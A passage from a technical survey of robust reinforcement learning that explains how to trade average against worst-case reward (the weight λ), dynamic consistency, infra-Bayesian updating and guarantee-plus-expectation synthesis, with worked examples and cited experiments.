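The effect of λ is easy to see in this example. The worst running cost at level h is cₕ + uₕ whatever the policy, so the mixed objective charges

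λ · cₕ + (1−λ) · (cₕ + uₕ) = cₕ + (1−λ) · uₕ

for running the machine. Each λ therefore gives an ordinary planning problem with a surcharge for uncertainty. The surcharge is largest for worn machines, which makes early replacement more attractive as λ falls.

Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy 300 times with costs drawn uniformly from the possible range. Policies with λ near 1 had the lowest mean cost but did worse on measures that penalize expensive runs heavily. Because the nominal costs were the true means in these simulations, the result is evidence that a mixture can help a risk-averse user, but it provides little evidence about protection against a wrong model.

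### Efficient policies that no weight selects

Varying λ finds every efficient trade-off only if the agent may randomize, which some designers can't allow. Lobo and colleagues point out that randomizing treatments outside a medical trial may be unethical, and that randomness makes a deployed policy harder to evaluate and diagnose.

Suppose the agent must pull the same arm in all ten rounds, and the middle arm now pays only 0.7 in A and 0.2 in B. Its average reward is 6 and its worst-case reward is 2. Neither of the other arms beats it on both criteria, so it is efficient. But no λ gives it the highest mixed score, because its score of 2 + 4λ is below the safe arm's 5 when λ is less than 3/4 and below the risky arm's 8λ when λ is more than 1/2.

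A floor of 2 on the worst-case reward selects the middle arm, because only the safe and middle arms meet it and the middle arm has the higher average. If the designer can randomize between arms, the middle arm is no longer efficient, because pulling the risky arm a third of the time and the safe arm otherwise gives the same average of 6 with a higher worst case of about 3.3.

In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2017) search directly for the efficient policies among those that assign one action to each state. They compare policies by worst-case, average and best-case return, where the average is the return in a single model with averaged parameters. Their exact algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy, changes the action in one state at a time, and discards a new policy if the one it came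 from is better. They prove that such changes can reach every efficient policy in at most as many rounds as there are states.

The drawback is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are already more than a million policies, and the number of efficient ones can also grow exponentially. For larger problems, a heuristic can find policies that are likely to be efficient.

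Randomizing doesn't remove every gap when the transitions are uncertain. The argument that two policies can always be blended relies on the agent tossing a coin before the run and remembering the result. A fixed policy can only toss a new coin at each step, which generally doesn't produce the same blend of returns in every environment.

### Algorithms for uncertain transitions

Uncertain transitions also make the computation much harder. Lobo and colleagues show that finding the best fixed policy for their soft-robust criterion, which mixes the average with the CVaR over environments, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even with all the weight on the average, because a single fixed policy must be chosen for several models at once.

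The first algorithm finds the best deterministic policy. It samples models that fit the recorded data and keeps a separate table of state-action frequencies for each. Binary variables force the agent to take the same action in a given state under every model. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers can handle only when it is small.

The second algorithm, soft-robust value iteration, makes two simplifications:

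- It computes the return in one model with averaged transition probabilities, where the exact criterion averages the returns of the separate models. The error is small if the policy visits the states about equally often under every model.
- It lets nature reweight the models separately in each state, which makes the uncertainty set rectangular. This does no harm if the models rank in the same order, from best to worst, in every state.

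The algorithm can solve the simplified problem one step at a time. When there are too many states to list, it approximates the values with a linear formula.

Lobo and colleagues tested both algorithms on pest control. The state was one of 51 levels of pest population, and the five actions were increasingly potent pesticides. The data were 300 transitions from a single episode. The optimal policy for the averaged model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. An earlier method based on the percentile criterion was safer but had a lower mean return. Over the range of weights, the soft-robust algorithms offered better combinations of mean and CVaR than the earlier methods.

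The second test was a simulator of tumor growth, in which the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. With a suitable weight, soft-robust value iteration outperformed two deep-learning methods on both the mean and the CVaR. Moving weight from the mean to the CVaR improved the CVaR on the 100 models used for planning, as expected, but this pattern did not fully hold on 50 new models. A designer who picks λ from a curve computed on the planning models may therefore get a different trade-off in use, and should check the curve on new models.

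### Methods that replace the weight

In several recent methods, the designer specifies something other than λ. Abate and colleagues' method for finding best-effort policies requires no number, since it only breaks ties among policies with the best worst-case reward. It first finds all of these policies, then keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns change between the worst and the best environment. Abate and colleagues prove that a best-effort policy with the best worst-case reward always exists.

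The experiments used a grid in which the robot sometimes slips and stays where it is. Each move came in two versions, one with a slip probability of p and one with an unknown slip probability of at most p. The versions tie in the worst case, but the second is never worse and usually better. PRISM, a popular program for analyzing Markov decision processes, mostly picked whichever version came first in the input file. On a grid of 10,000 states, it chose the better version in 85% of states when that version came first and in 21% when it came last. With the best-case step added, the better version was chosen in 100% of states in every test. The step added about two seconds on the small grids and five or six on the largest, where PRISM alone took about 50.

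The gain takes little extra computation, but it depends on several policies tying for the best worst-case reward. As a next step, Abate and colleagues propose considering policies that come close to the best worst case, which would bring the method nearer to a real trade-off.

Andam and colleagues' method takes as input a tolerance, the largest share of its normal return that the policy may lose when an attacker distorts its observations. They can't compute this loss exactly, so after each batch of runs they compare an estimated upper bound on it with the tolerance and adjust the weight on robustness accordingly. They tested the method on three simulated robots, using 2,328 attackers for each policy on each robot. The table compares one of their methods with a version that uses the same penalty at a fixed weight. "Under attack" is the lowest return across three families of attack.

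| Robot | Fixed weight, no attack | Fixed weight, under attack | Adjusted weight, no attack | Adjusted weight, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

The improvement on Walker2d is large. On Hopper, the adjusted weight reduced the normal return by more than a third and did not improve the return under attack, although another version of the method did better there.

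The tolerance still needs tuning. Of the three values tested, 20% gave the most consistent results. With a tolerance of 10%, one method's return under attack on HalfCheetah was 888, compared with 4,680 at 20%. The tolerance also doesn't reliably predict the actual loss. With a tolerance of 20% on Hopper, the same method's return fell from 2,617 to 1,526 under one family of attacks, a loss of 42%. One possible reason is that the algorithm leaves out part of the upper bound to keep training stable.

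Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, control the attacker. Training against strong attacks can make a task impossible, so that the agent learns nothing, while weak attacks teach it little. Their example is a narrow bridge. An agent that loses its sight in an open field can recover, but on the bridge it will fall. They therefore vary the strength of the attack by state. At each state, a fraction f of the gap between the nominal and the worst-case return must remain within the agent's reach:

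value under attack ≥ worst-case value + f · (nominal value − worst-case value)

The fraction f works much like λ. Apart from a correction term, the agent prefers a safer action when the worst-case gain exceeds f/(1−f) times the nominal loss, the same exchange rate as in the mixed objective with λ = f. But the rule applies to each state and action separately, which complicates the computation. Averaging each action's nominal and worst-case values with weights f and 1−f generally doesn't give the correct values for any one environment. For small problems with a known model, Schott and colleagues instead weaken the attack wherever the value drops below the target and strengthen it elsewhere. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates how much each attack strength would lower the value.

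In tests on HalfCheetah with distorted observations, agents trained with f between about 0.5 and 0.8 were the most robust to a moderate attack, and f = 0.7 was best over the whole range of attack strengths. Agents trained against a constant attack strength did well mainly near that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but less than f = 0.7. These results come from one robot and one type of attack, so 0.7 is not a general recommendation.

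### Reading the weight off the curve

Xu and Mannor see no good general method for choosing the weight λ in advance. They recommend computing the whole trade-off curve and letting the decision maker choose a point on it. For example, one point might have a nominal cost of 16.8 and a worst-case cost of 29.3, and another a nominal cost of 18.8 and a worst-case cost of 25.7.

If a designer wants to start from λ, it helps to convert it into an exchange rate. Under the mixed objective, one more unit of average reward is worth a loss of up to λ/(1−λ) units of worst-case reward. That is 1 unit at λ = 0.5, 4 units at λ = 0.8 and 19 units at λ = 0.95.

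The curve also shows how precisely λ must be chosen. In the first version of the three-armed machine, the middle arm is best for every λ between 0.36 and 0.77, so two people who disagree about whether λ should be 0.4 or 0.7 would still choose the same policy. But near a kink, a small change in λ can change the policy completely.

When the weighted problem is hard to solve, a designer can trace the trade-off curve by varying a limit on the worst case. *Optimality and robustness in path-planning under initial uncertainty* (2021) does this for a vehicle whose situation is initially uncertain, minimizing the average cost under a hard cap on the worst-case cost. Sometimes the best path's worst-case cost is below the cap. The designer then has a better guarantee than requested, and lowering the cap slightly would not raise the average cost.

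### The size and shape of the uncertainty set

A value of λ has meaning only relative to an uncertainty set. In the maintenance problem, the surcharge for running a worn machine is (1−λ) · uₕ, so planning with λ = 0.5 gives the same policies as planning purely for the worst case with ranges half as wide. Lobo and colleagues used this kind of substitution in their pest control experiment. The earlier methods had no weight to vary, so the researchers shrank those methods' uncertainty sets to produce comparable curves.

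Many researchers therefore leave out λ and tune the radius of the set, which is how far an environment may differ from the nominal model. In an experiment with several learning agents in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), a small radius brought most of the benefit of robustness and lowered the average return only slightly when the environment did not change. Without any change, the average return was 0.366 for a radius of 0 and about 0.33 to 0.35 for positive radii. After a large change in the transitions, it was 0.037 for a radius of 0, 0.214 for 0.1 and 0.254 for 0.2, with no clear improvement at larger radii.

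The best radius varies between problems. On a task with a pole, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) found that a radius of 0.6 gave returns 30% to 160% higher than a radius of 0.2 under various disturbances. The paper suggests increasing the radius until the gains level off, which happened at around 0.4 to 0.6. That rule is based only on performance under disturbance, so a designer who follows it should also check the nominal return.

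If the uncertainty set is small enough, neither λ nor the radius matters much. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for long-run reward per step, some nominal-optimal policy has a worst-case reward within σ · H₀ of the best achievable, where σ is the radius and H₀ is a constant of the problem. Because this policy also has the best nominal reward, its mixed score is within (1−λ) · σ · H₀ of the optimum for every λ. If that gap is too small to matter to the designer, solving the nominal problem is enough.

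The set usually shrinks as data accumulate. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) studies agents that evaluate each step at a chosen quantile of their current beliefs, where a low quantile makes the agent cautious. The effect of a fixed quantile on the estimated return shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to a tenth. If the set already shrinks with the evidence, following Ellsberg's advice to raise λ as evidence grows reduces caution twice for the same reason.

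The shape of the uncertainty set can determine whether there is a trade-off at all. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, compared two sets around the same nominal model. One was s-rectangular, and the other coupled the deviations through a few common factors. At the largest of the three set sizes, the nominal-optimal policy had a worst-case score of 85.46 over the s-rectangular set, and planning for the worst case raised it to 86.62. Over the coupled set, both policies scored 90.04, so to two decimals the nominal policy was best on both criteria and the choice of λ did not matter.

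A poorly chosen set of environments can make the mixed objective less cautious. If the original two-armed machine includes environment C, in which neither arm ever gives a reward, all policies have the same worst-case reward, and only the average distinguishes them. If C also has a negligible prior probability, the risky arm is best for every positive λ, not only above 5/8. Schott and colleagues similarly prove that if the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the best policy under the scaled attack is also the best nominal policy. A designer can test for this problem by removing the most extreme environments one at a time and recomputing the curve. If removing a barely plausible environment changes the recommended policy, the designer needs to review the set before adjusting λ.

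## Why does the best policy depend on what has happened so far?

An agent in a known environment can act optimally using only the current state. The same is true if the designer cares only about the worst case over a rectangular set. But if the designer maximizes a weighted sum of average and worst-case reward, the agent may also need to remember what happened earlier. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example in which λ is 0.5, the rewards are known and some transition probabilities are not.

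### The same state reached by two routes

The agent starts in state s1 and moves to s2 or s3 with probability 0.5 each. From s3, it always moves to s5. In the nominal model, it always moves from s2 to s4, where it collects a reward of 10. But the true probability of that move may be anything from 0 to 1, and if the move fails, the agent goes to s5.

The agent makes one decision, in s5. A safe action gives a reward of 5. A gamble gives 8 under the nominal model, but the true probability of getting 8 may also be anything from 0 to 1, and otherwise the gamble gives 4. In the worst environment, both unknown probabilities are 0.

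| Action in s5 after s2 | Action in s5 after s3 | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe | Gamble | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Gamble | Safe | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

A fixed policy must act the same way at s5 whichever route led there. If it gambles with probability q, it scores 6.25 + 0.25q, so no fixed policy scores more than 6.5. The best policy scores 6.75 because it chooses its action at s5 based on the route taken.

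The route matters because the nominal model never leads from s2 to s5, so an agent that arrives that way knows that the nominal model is false. The 8 that the model predicts is then irrelevant, and the agent should compare a safe 5 with a possible 4. Arriving through s3 is equally likely under both models, so it gives no evidence about which model is true. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, which is more than 5.

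Xu and Mannor attribute the problem to the mixed objective, which takes expectations over two different probability distributions. For example, the chance of reaching s5 through s2 is zero in the nominal run and one half in the worst-case run. Planning backward with one number per state therefore fails, although it works when only the rewards are uncertain.

The policy with memory is strictly better than every fixed policy for any λ between 1/4 and 1, not just λ = 0.5. Its advantage peaks at 0.3, when λ is 0.4. When λ is 1/4 or less, the safe action is best on both routes.

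Remembering one of two routes is easy, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the designer knew the worst environment in advance, the agent could summarize its history in a single number, the current probability that it is in the nominal model. But the worst environment depends on the policy, which the designer is still trying to find. Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem may be intractable in general.

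### How replanning can undo a good plan

Many control systems recompute their plan at every step. Suppose an agent does this with the mixed objective, using λ = 0.5 each time. At s5, it values the gamble at 6 and the safe action at 5, regardless of how it got there. So it always gambles, and its policy scores 6.5 instead of 6.75.

This agent is dynamically inconsistent. Before the run, it prefers the plan of playing safe after s2. Once it has gone through s2 to s5, it prefers to gamble, even though its plan had already allowed for this event. If two policies differ only in what they do after a certain history, a dynamically consistent agent ranks them the same way before the run and after that history. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes this from time consistency, which requires only that the best choice stay the same.

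The agent's mistake is to reset the weight to λ in the middle of the run. In the one-coin form of the mixed objective, λ is the probability that the whole run takes place in the nominal model. The agent should update it like any other probability:

- After s2 and s5, the probability of the nominal model is 0, so the gamble is worth 4 and the agent plays safe.
- After s3 and s5, the probability is still 0.5, so the gamble is worth 6 and the agent takes it.

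These are the choices that the best plan makes.

### When updating the probabilities is not enough

Conditioning on the history worked in this example because the same environment is worst before and after the observation. In other problems, a different environment becomes the worst after the observation.

In a variant of the two-armed slot machine, a light shows green or red with equal probability before the first pull. If it shows green, the run ends at once, and the agent receives a bonus of 12 in environment B and nothing in A. If it shows red, the agent must choose one arm and pull it ten times.

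| Arm chosen after red | Expected return in A | Expected return in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 | 5 |
| Safe | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 | 2.5 |

Before the light comes on, the risky arm has the better worst case. If the light then shows red, the agent learns nothing about its environment, because red is equally likely in A and B. But if it recalculates the worst case for the rest of the run, the risky arm scores 0 and the safe arm scores 5, so it switches to the safe arm. An agent that does this has a worst-case reward of 2.5, half of what it could have guaranteed.

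The mixed objective has the same problem. With λ = 0.5 and a prior probability of 0.8 for A, the risky arm scores 5.1 and the safe arm 3.1 before the light comes on. After the light turns red, the risky arm scores 4 and the safe arm 5. The ranking reverses because the second calculation leaves out the bonus that made the risky arm acceptable in B.

In this example, the agent would do better to ignore the light. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* reports games in which the best worst-case rule is to ignore all the available information.

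A bonus the agent can no longer receive can still affect its choice, which conflicts with consequentialism, the view in decision theory that only what can still happen should matter. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that worst-case agents can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency only under certain restrictions. Without those restrictions, the agent must give up one of the two, and researchers disagree about which. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) treats dynamic consistency as a fundamental part of rationality, while *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* relaxes it.

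The case for consistency is stronger when a designer scores whole policies before deployment, because worst-case reward and the mixed objective are both defined over the entire run. An agent that reconsiders halfway may follow a policy that the designer would have rejected.

Rectangularity is one of the restrictions that reconcile the two principles. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that a worst-case agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of probability distributions is rectangular. According to *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), a rectangular set must contain every combination of probabilities for the observation with beliefs that the agent could hold after each possible observation.

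The set containing A and B is not rectangular. To make it so, the designer would have to add a world in which green gives no reward, as in A, and neither does the risky arm, as in B. The risky arm then has a worst case of 0 and the safe arm one of 2.5, so the agent plans from the start to use the safe arm and keeps to that plan. But it does so because of a world the designer considers impossible, and it gives up a guarantee of 5 in the possible worlds.

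### Keeping the value of branches that did not happen

The other solution is to keep the original set and change the update. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* cites work by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showing that a consistent update must depend on which options the agent had and what it chose earlier. Infra-Bayesianism uses this kind of update.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning under Knightian uncertainty. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains that it grew out of a research program by Vanessa Kosoy. One motivation is that the real world is too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to model it exactly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept implementation for reinforcement learning.

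The basic object is a scaled probability distribution with an offset. It assigns a value to a return function f, which gives the return for each complete history:

value(f) = c · E[f] + b

The expectation E is taken over histories with probability distribution μ, which depends on the environment and the policy. The scale c and the offset b are nonnegative. Before the run, each environment in the uncertainty set has c = 1 and b = 0, so its value is the ordinary expected return.

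The agent holds a set of these objects. The lower expectation of f is the lowest value any member of the set assigns to f, and the agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. Before any observation, this is plain worst-case planning.

After an observation, the agent changes each member of the set in two ways:

1. It removes the histories that the observation has ruled out and leaves the probabilities of the others as they were, so they may now add up to less than 1.
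2. It calculates how much the removed histories contributed to the expected return and adds that amount to the offset.

A red light on the slot machine rules out the bonus branch, which had contributed 0 in A and 0.5 × 12 = 6 in B.

| Environment | Remaining probability | Offset | Risky arm | Safe arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0 = 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 × 0 + 6 = 6 | 0.5 × 5 + 6 = 8.5 |
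| Lower expectation | | | 5 | 2.5 |

These are the same scores as before the light came on, so the agent keeps to its plan. Finally, it rescales the whole set so that a return of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a return of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. The rescaling subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change.

The remaining probabilities also show how likely the observation was in each environment. Suppose it had a probability of 0.5 in one environment and 0.01 in another. Conditioning each environment separately would rescale both totals to 1 and lose this difference. The infra-Bayesian update leaves the second environment with a total of only 0.01, so the agent's next choices have little effect on that environment's value.

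### The mixed objective as an infra-Bayesian belief

Infra-Bayesianism has two ways to combine hypotheses. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight and consists of all the weighted averages that take one member from each hypothesis's set. A Knightian mixture puts all the members into one set without weights, so the lower expectation is that of the worst member.

The mixed objective can be built by nesting the two kinds of mixture. The inner one is the Knightian mixture of all environments in the uncertainty set. The outer one is a classical mixture that gives weight 1−λ to the inner mixture and λ to the nominal model. Each member of the outer mixture gives weight λ to the nominal model and 1−λ to one environment from the uncertainty set, so the lower expectation of the return is the mixed objective in its one-coin form. If the designer has a prior, a classical mixture of the environments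 replaces the nominal model. The infra-Bayesian update is therefore a consistent way to update the mixed objective for any λ.

In Xu and Mannor's example, suppose the agent has gone through s2 to s5 and had planned to gamble after s3. In the worst case, the branches it has ruled out contribute 5.5 to the offset, with 4.5 from the nominal model and 1 from the worst environment. The remaining branch has a weight of 0.25, entirely from the worst environment. The safe action scores 5.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.75 and the gamble scores 5.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 6.5, as in the original plan. Ordinary conditioning gave the right answer here because the same environment is worst for both actions, so the offset adds 5.5 to each.

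The kind of mixture matters for environment C, in which neither arm ever gives a reward. Combining C with A and B in a Knightian mixture leaves all policies tied, as in ordinary worst-case planning. A classical mixture that gives C a weight of 5% multiplies every policy's score by 0.95, which does not change the ranking. A designer can therefore reserve Knightian mixtures for questions where no sensible probability is available.

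To stay consistent, the agent has to keep its plan for the branches that did not happen, or at least their value. The offset depends on what the agent would have earned in those branches, which depends on what it would have done there. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

The computation is manageable in small problems. Aryal and colleagues can store only the corners of the set because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners. Their implementation covers problems without states, such as slot machines. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also covers problems with states in which each transition has its own set of possible distributions. For endless discounted runs, such problems always have an optimal policy that needs no memory, much like problems with the rectangular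 sets in Grand-Clément's theorem. The mixed objective needs memory because its single coin flip applies to all the steps.

### Reward that the agent has already earned

An agent can also need memory when it has nothing to learn. Suppose the designer knows that the risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.8, independently in each round, and that the safe arm pays 0.5. The designer wants a high expected return but insists on a total of at least 4 in every run. This requirement is stricter than a floor on worst-case reward, because it must also hold despite bad luck in a known environment.

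| Policy | Lowest possible return | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 0 | 8 |
| Always safe | 5 | 5 |
| Risky in two rounds fixed in advance | 4 | 5.6 |
| Risky whenever a loss would still leave 4 within reach | 4 | about 7.87 |

The last policy allows two losses at the start and one more for every win. It keeps nearly all of the expected return because it rarely has to stop gambling. To follow it, the agent must know how much it has already earned. If the agent were maximizing only expected return in a known environment, past earnings couldn't affect the best next action, because they add the same amount to the return of every option.

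*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) studies this combination under the name "beyond worst-case synthesis". The designer sets two thresholds. Every run's return must exceed the first, whatever the environment does, and the expected return under the nominal model must exceed the second. The environment may depart from the nominal model at any step, so this is a form of changing nature. The task is to find a policy with finite memory that meets both thresholds, or show that none exists.

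The paper's introductory example is a commuter who must get to work within 60 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling always meets the limit but averages 45 minutes. The best plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.45, but it requires the commuter to keep count of the delays.

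For problems like this, where the aim is to reach a goal at low cost, the algorithm has three stages:

1. It adds the cost so far to the state, up to the limit.
2. It removes every state from which the environment could force the total cost to the limit or beyond.
3. It finds the policy with the lowest expected cost among the states that remain.

No policy in the reduced problem can violate the guarantee, so the third stage is ordinary planning for the average.

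A second example from the paper shows how much memory this may take. The total cost must stay below 13, and a sure route to the goal costs 6. The agent can also make an attempt that costs 2 and succeeds half the time, and it can try again if it fails.

| Attempts before taking the sure route | Highest possible cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.25 |
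| 4 | 14 | 4.125 |

The best policy that respects the limit makes up to three attempts. An agent that can't count its attempts has to take the sure route immediately, at a cost of 6, because otherwise it might keep failing forever. In larger versions of the problem, the best number of attempts is about a quarter of the limit, so the agent needs more memory as the limit rises.

### Switching between expected-value play and guaranteed play

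Bruyère and colleagues also consider endless runs in which the designer cares about the long-run reward per step. There the agent can recover from any finite loss, so it can alternate between two simple policies. They first subtract the required minimum from every reward, which turns the guarantee into a long-run reward per step above 0. The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. For K steps, it follows the policy with the best expected reward and keeps a running total.
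2. If the total is positive, it goes back to the first step.
3. Otherwise, it follows the policy with the best guarantee for L steps and then goes back to the first step.

In one example, a safe cycle of two steps always pays 2, and a risky cycle of two steps pays either −X or X + 5 with equal probability. The risky cycle averages 1.25 per step against 1 for the safe cycle, but an agent that always takes the risky cycle could keep losing. If X is 100, the agent needs 51 safe cycles after a single loss to bring its total above zero.

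The guarantee holds if L is large enough to make up for the largest loss possible in K steps. Every period then ends with a positive total, which must be at least 1 because the rewards are whole numbers. No period is longer than K + L steps, so the long-run reward per step is at least 1/(K + L).

A long recovery phase hardly lowers the average when K is large, because the chance of needing one falls exponentially as K grows, while L has to grow only polynomially. In the example, the chance that 100,000 risky cycles in a row leave the agent with a loss is below one in a trillion, and about 5 million safe cycles are enough to recover from the largest possible loss. The expected reward per step can therefore come as close to 1.25 as the designer likes.

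This works only in a group of states that the agent can stay in forever under the nominal model, and in which it can secure a positive long-run reward against every move possible under that model. The algorithm finds these groups and steers the agent toward the ones with the highest expected reward. If the agent has not reached one after a set number of steps, it switches permanently to the guaranteed policy.

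The environment may also make a move that has probability zero under the nominal model, in which case the agent switches permanently to the guaranteed policy. This doesn't lower the expected reward, because the switch never happens under the nominal model. The same reasoning applies in Xu and Mannor's example, where arriving in s5 through s2 shows that the nominal model is false, so only the worst case still matters.

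With finite memory, there may be no best policy, because a larger K can always increase the reward slightly. Unlimited memory can help much more. In one example, the long-run reward must stay above −1.5 per step. A risky loop pays 4 with probability 0.9 and −4 otherwise, and the agent can leave it at any time for a safe loop that pays −1 per step forever. An agent with an unlimited counter can stay in the risky loop as long as its total reward is positive. In most runs the total never falls back to zero, so the agent never has to leave. A finite counter has a maximum value, so a long enough losing streak will eventually bring it down to zero, even if the true total is still far above zero. The agent then has to leave to protect the guarantee, so its expected long-run reward is −1 per step.

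The table shows how requiring both a guarantee and a good average affects the time and memory needed. "Pseudo-polynomial" means that the time or memory grows with the values of the numbers in the problem, such as the cost limit, and not just with how many digits they have.

| | Guarantee alone | Average alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run reward: difficulty | in NP and coNP | polynomial | in NP and coNP |
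| Cost of reaching a goal: difficulty | polynomial | polynomial | pseudo-polynomial, NP-hard |
| Memory, for either problem | none | none | pseudo-polynomial |

For long-run reward, maximizing the average while guaranteeing a worst case is in the same complexity class as guaranteeing the worst case alone. No polynomial-time algorithm for either problem was known when the paper appeared. For shortest-path problems, such as minimizing the time to reach a goal, doing both is harder than doing either alone. The algorithm is fast when the limit is a small number, such as 60 minutes, but expressing the same limit in milliseconds would make its table of states 60,000 times as large.

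## When does an agent that learns do better than a fixed policy?

The simple learner for the slot machine tries the risky arm in the first round, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise switches to the safe arm for the rest of the run. It earns 10 in environment A. In environment B, it earns nothing in the first round and 0.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 4.5.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average reward | Worst-case reward | Mixed score |
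|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safe pulls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten risky pulls | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8λ |
| Try the risky arm once | 10 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 + 4.4λ |

The learner does better than pulling the risky arm ten times for every λ, because it earns as much in A and more in B. It does better than pulling the safe arm ten times when λ is above about 0.11. For a fixed policy, the risky arm is worth pulling only when λ is above 5/8.

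Learning also gives up much less worst-case reward for each unit of average reward gained. Replacing ten safe pulls with the learner raises the average reward by 3.9 and lowers the worst case by 0.5, a gain of 7.8 units for each unit lost. Replacing safe pulls with risky ones gains only 0.6 units for each unit lost. If a designer requires a worst-case reward of at least 4, a fixed policy can average 5.6, while the learner averages 8.9.

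For a run of T rounds, the learner has an average reward of 0.9T − 0.1 and a worst-case reward of 0.5T − 0.5. It has a higher mixed score than both fixed arms when

λ > 1.25/(T + 1)

| Rounds | Learner's average per round | Learner's worst case per round | λ above which the trial pull pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.495 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.8999 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |

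The trial reduces the total reward in B by 0.5 however long the run is, while the gain in A grows with the number of rounds left. With only one round, the threshold is 5/8 again, because the agent has no later round in which to use what it learned. The example is unusually favorable to learners, since the agent can tell A from B after a single pull. Noisy payoffs would lengthen the trial and increase the loss.

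### Raising the average and raising the guarantee

In this example, learning improves the average but not the best achievable worst-case reward, which is still 5. No agent could guarantee more, because even one that knew it was in B could earn only 5 there. The same limit applies in general. If J*(e) is the highest expected return that any policy can reach in environment e, then for every policy

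worst(π) ≤ minₑ J*(e)

Whether learning can raise the guarantee depends on how close a fixed policy comes to this limit. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that for rectangular sets and discounted returns, fixed policies can reach this limit or come arbitrarily close. As in Grand-Clément's theorem, memory therefore can't raise the guarantee, even against static nature, so the only reason to learn with a rectangular set is to improve the average reward.

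In a coupled set, a learner can guarantee much more than a fixed policy. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0 in environment A, and the rewards are swapped in B. The limit is now 10, because an agent that knew its environment would earn 1 in every round. A fixed policy that pulls the left arm with probability q earns 10q on average in A and 10(1−q) in B, so it can't guarantee more than 5. A learner can choose its first arm by a coin toss and then use whichever arm gives 1. Half the time it misses the reward in the first round, but it earns 1 in every later round, so it earns 9.5 on average in both environments.

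This gain disappears if the set also includes an environment halfway between A and B, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in every round. Every policy has an expected return of 5 there, so no agent can guarantee more than 5. Wang and colleagues prove a general version for s-rectangular sets, in which unknowns in different states are independent. Learning can't raise the guarantee if the set for each state also contains every weighted average of its members and the agent may randomize.

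If a designer adds environments between the plausible ones to be safe, learning may therefore no longer improve the worst-case reward. The average reward hardly changes if the added environment is unlikely. With a prior probability of 5% on the halfway environment, the learner still averages about 9.3.

A policy can sometimes guarantee a higher return by varying its actions with the time step, without recording any history. In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent starts in a state with two actions. The first action leaves it there in one environment and always moves it elsewhere permanently in the other. If the agent takes the first action and is still in the starting state one step later, it must be in the first environment, where the second action is better. A policy that takes the first action at step one and the second at step two guarantees a discounted return of 1.2, while the best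 fixed policy guarantees 1.

### A Bayesian learner with a tilted prior

The trial-pull learner is easy to find because the slot machine is so simple. For larger problems with static nature, there is a general description of the best agent for a given λ. In its one-coin form, the mixed objective is a policy's lowest expected return over all priors of the form

λ p(e) + (1−λ) μ(e)

where p is the designer's prior and nature chooses μ. Such a mixture can be called a tilted prior.

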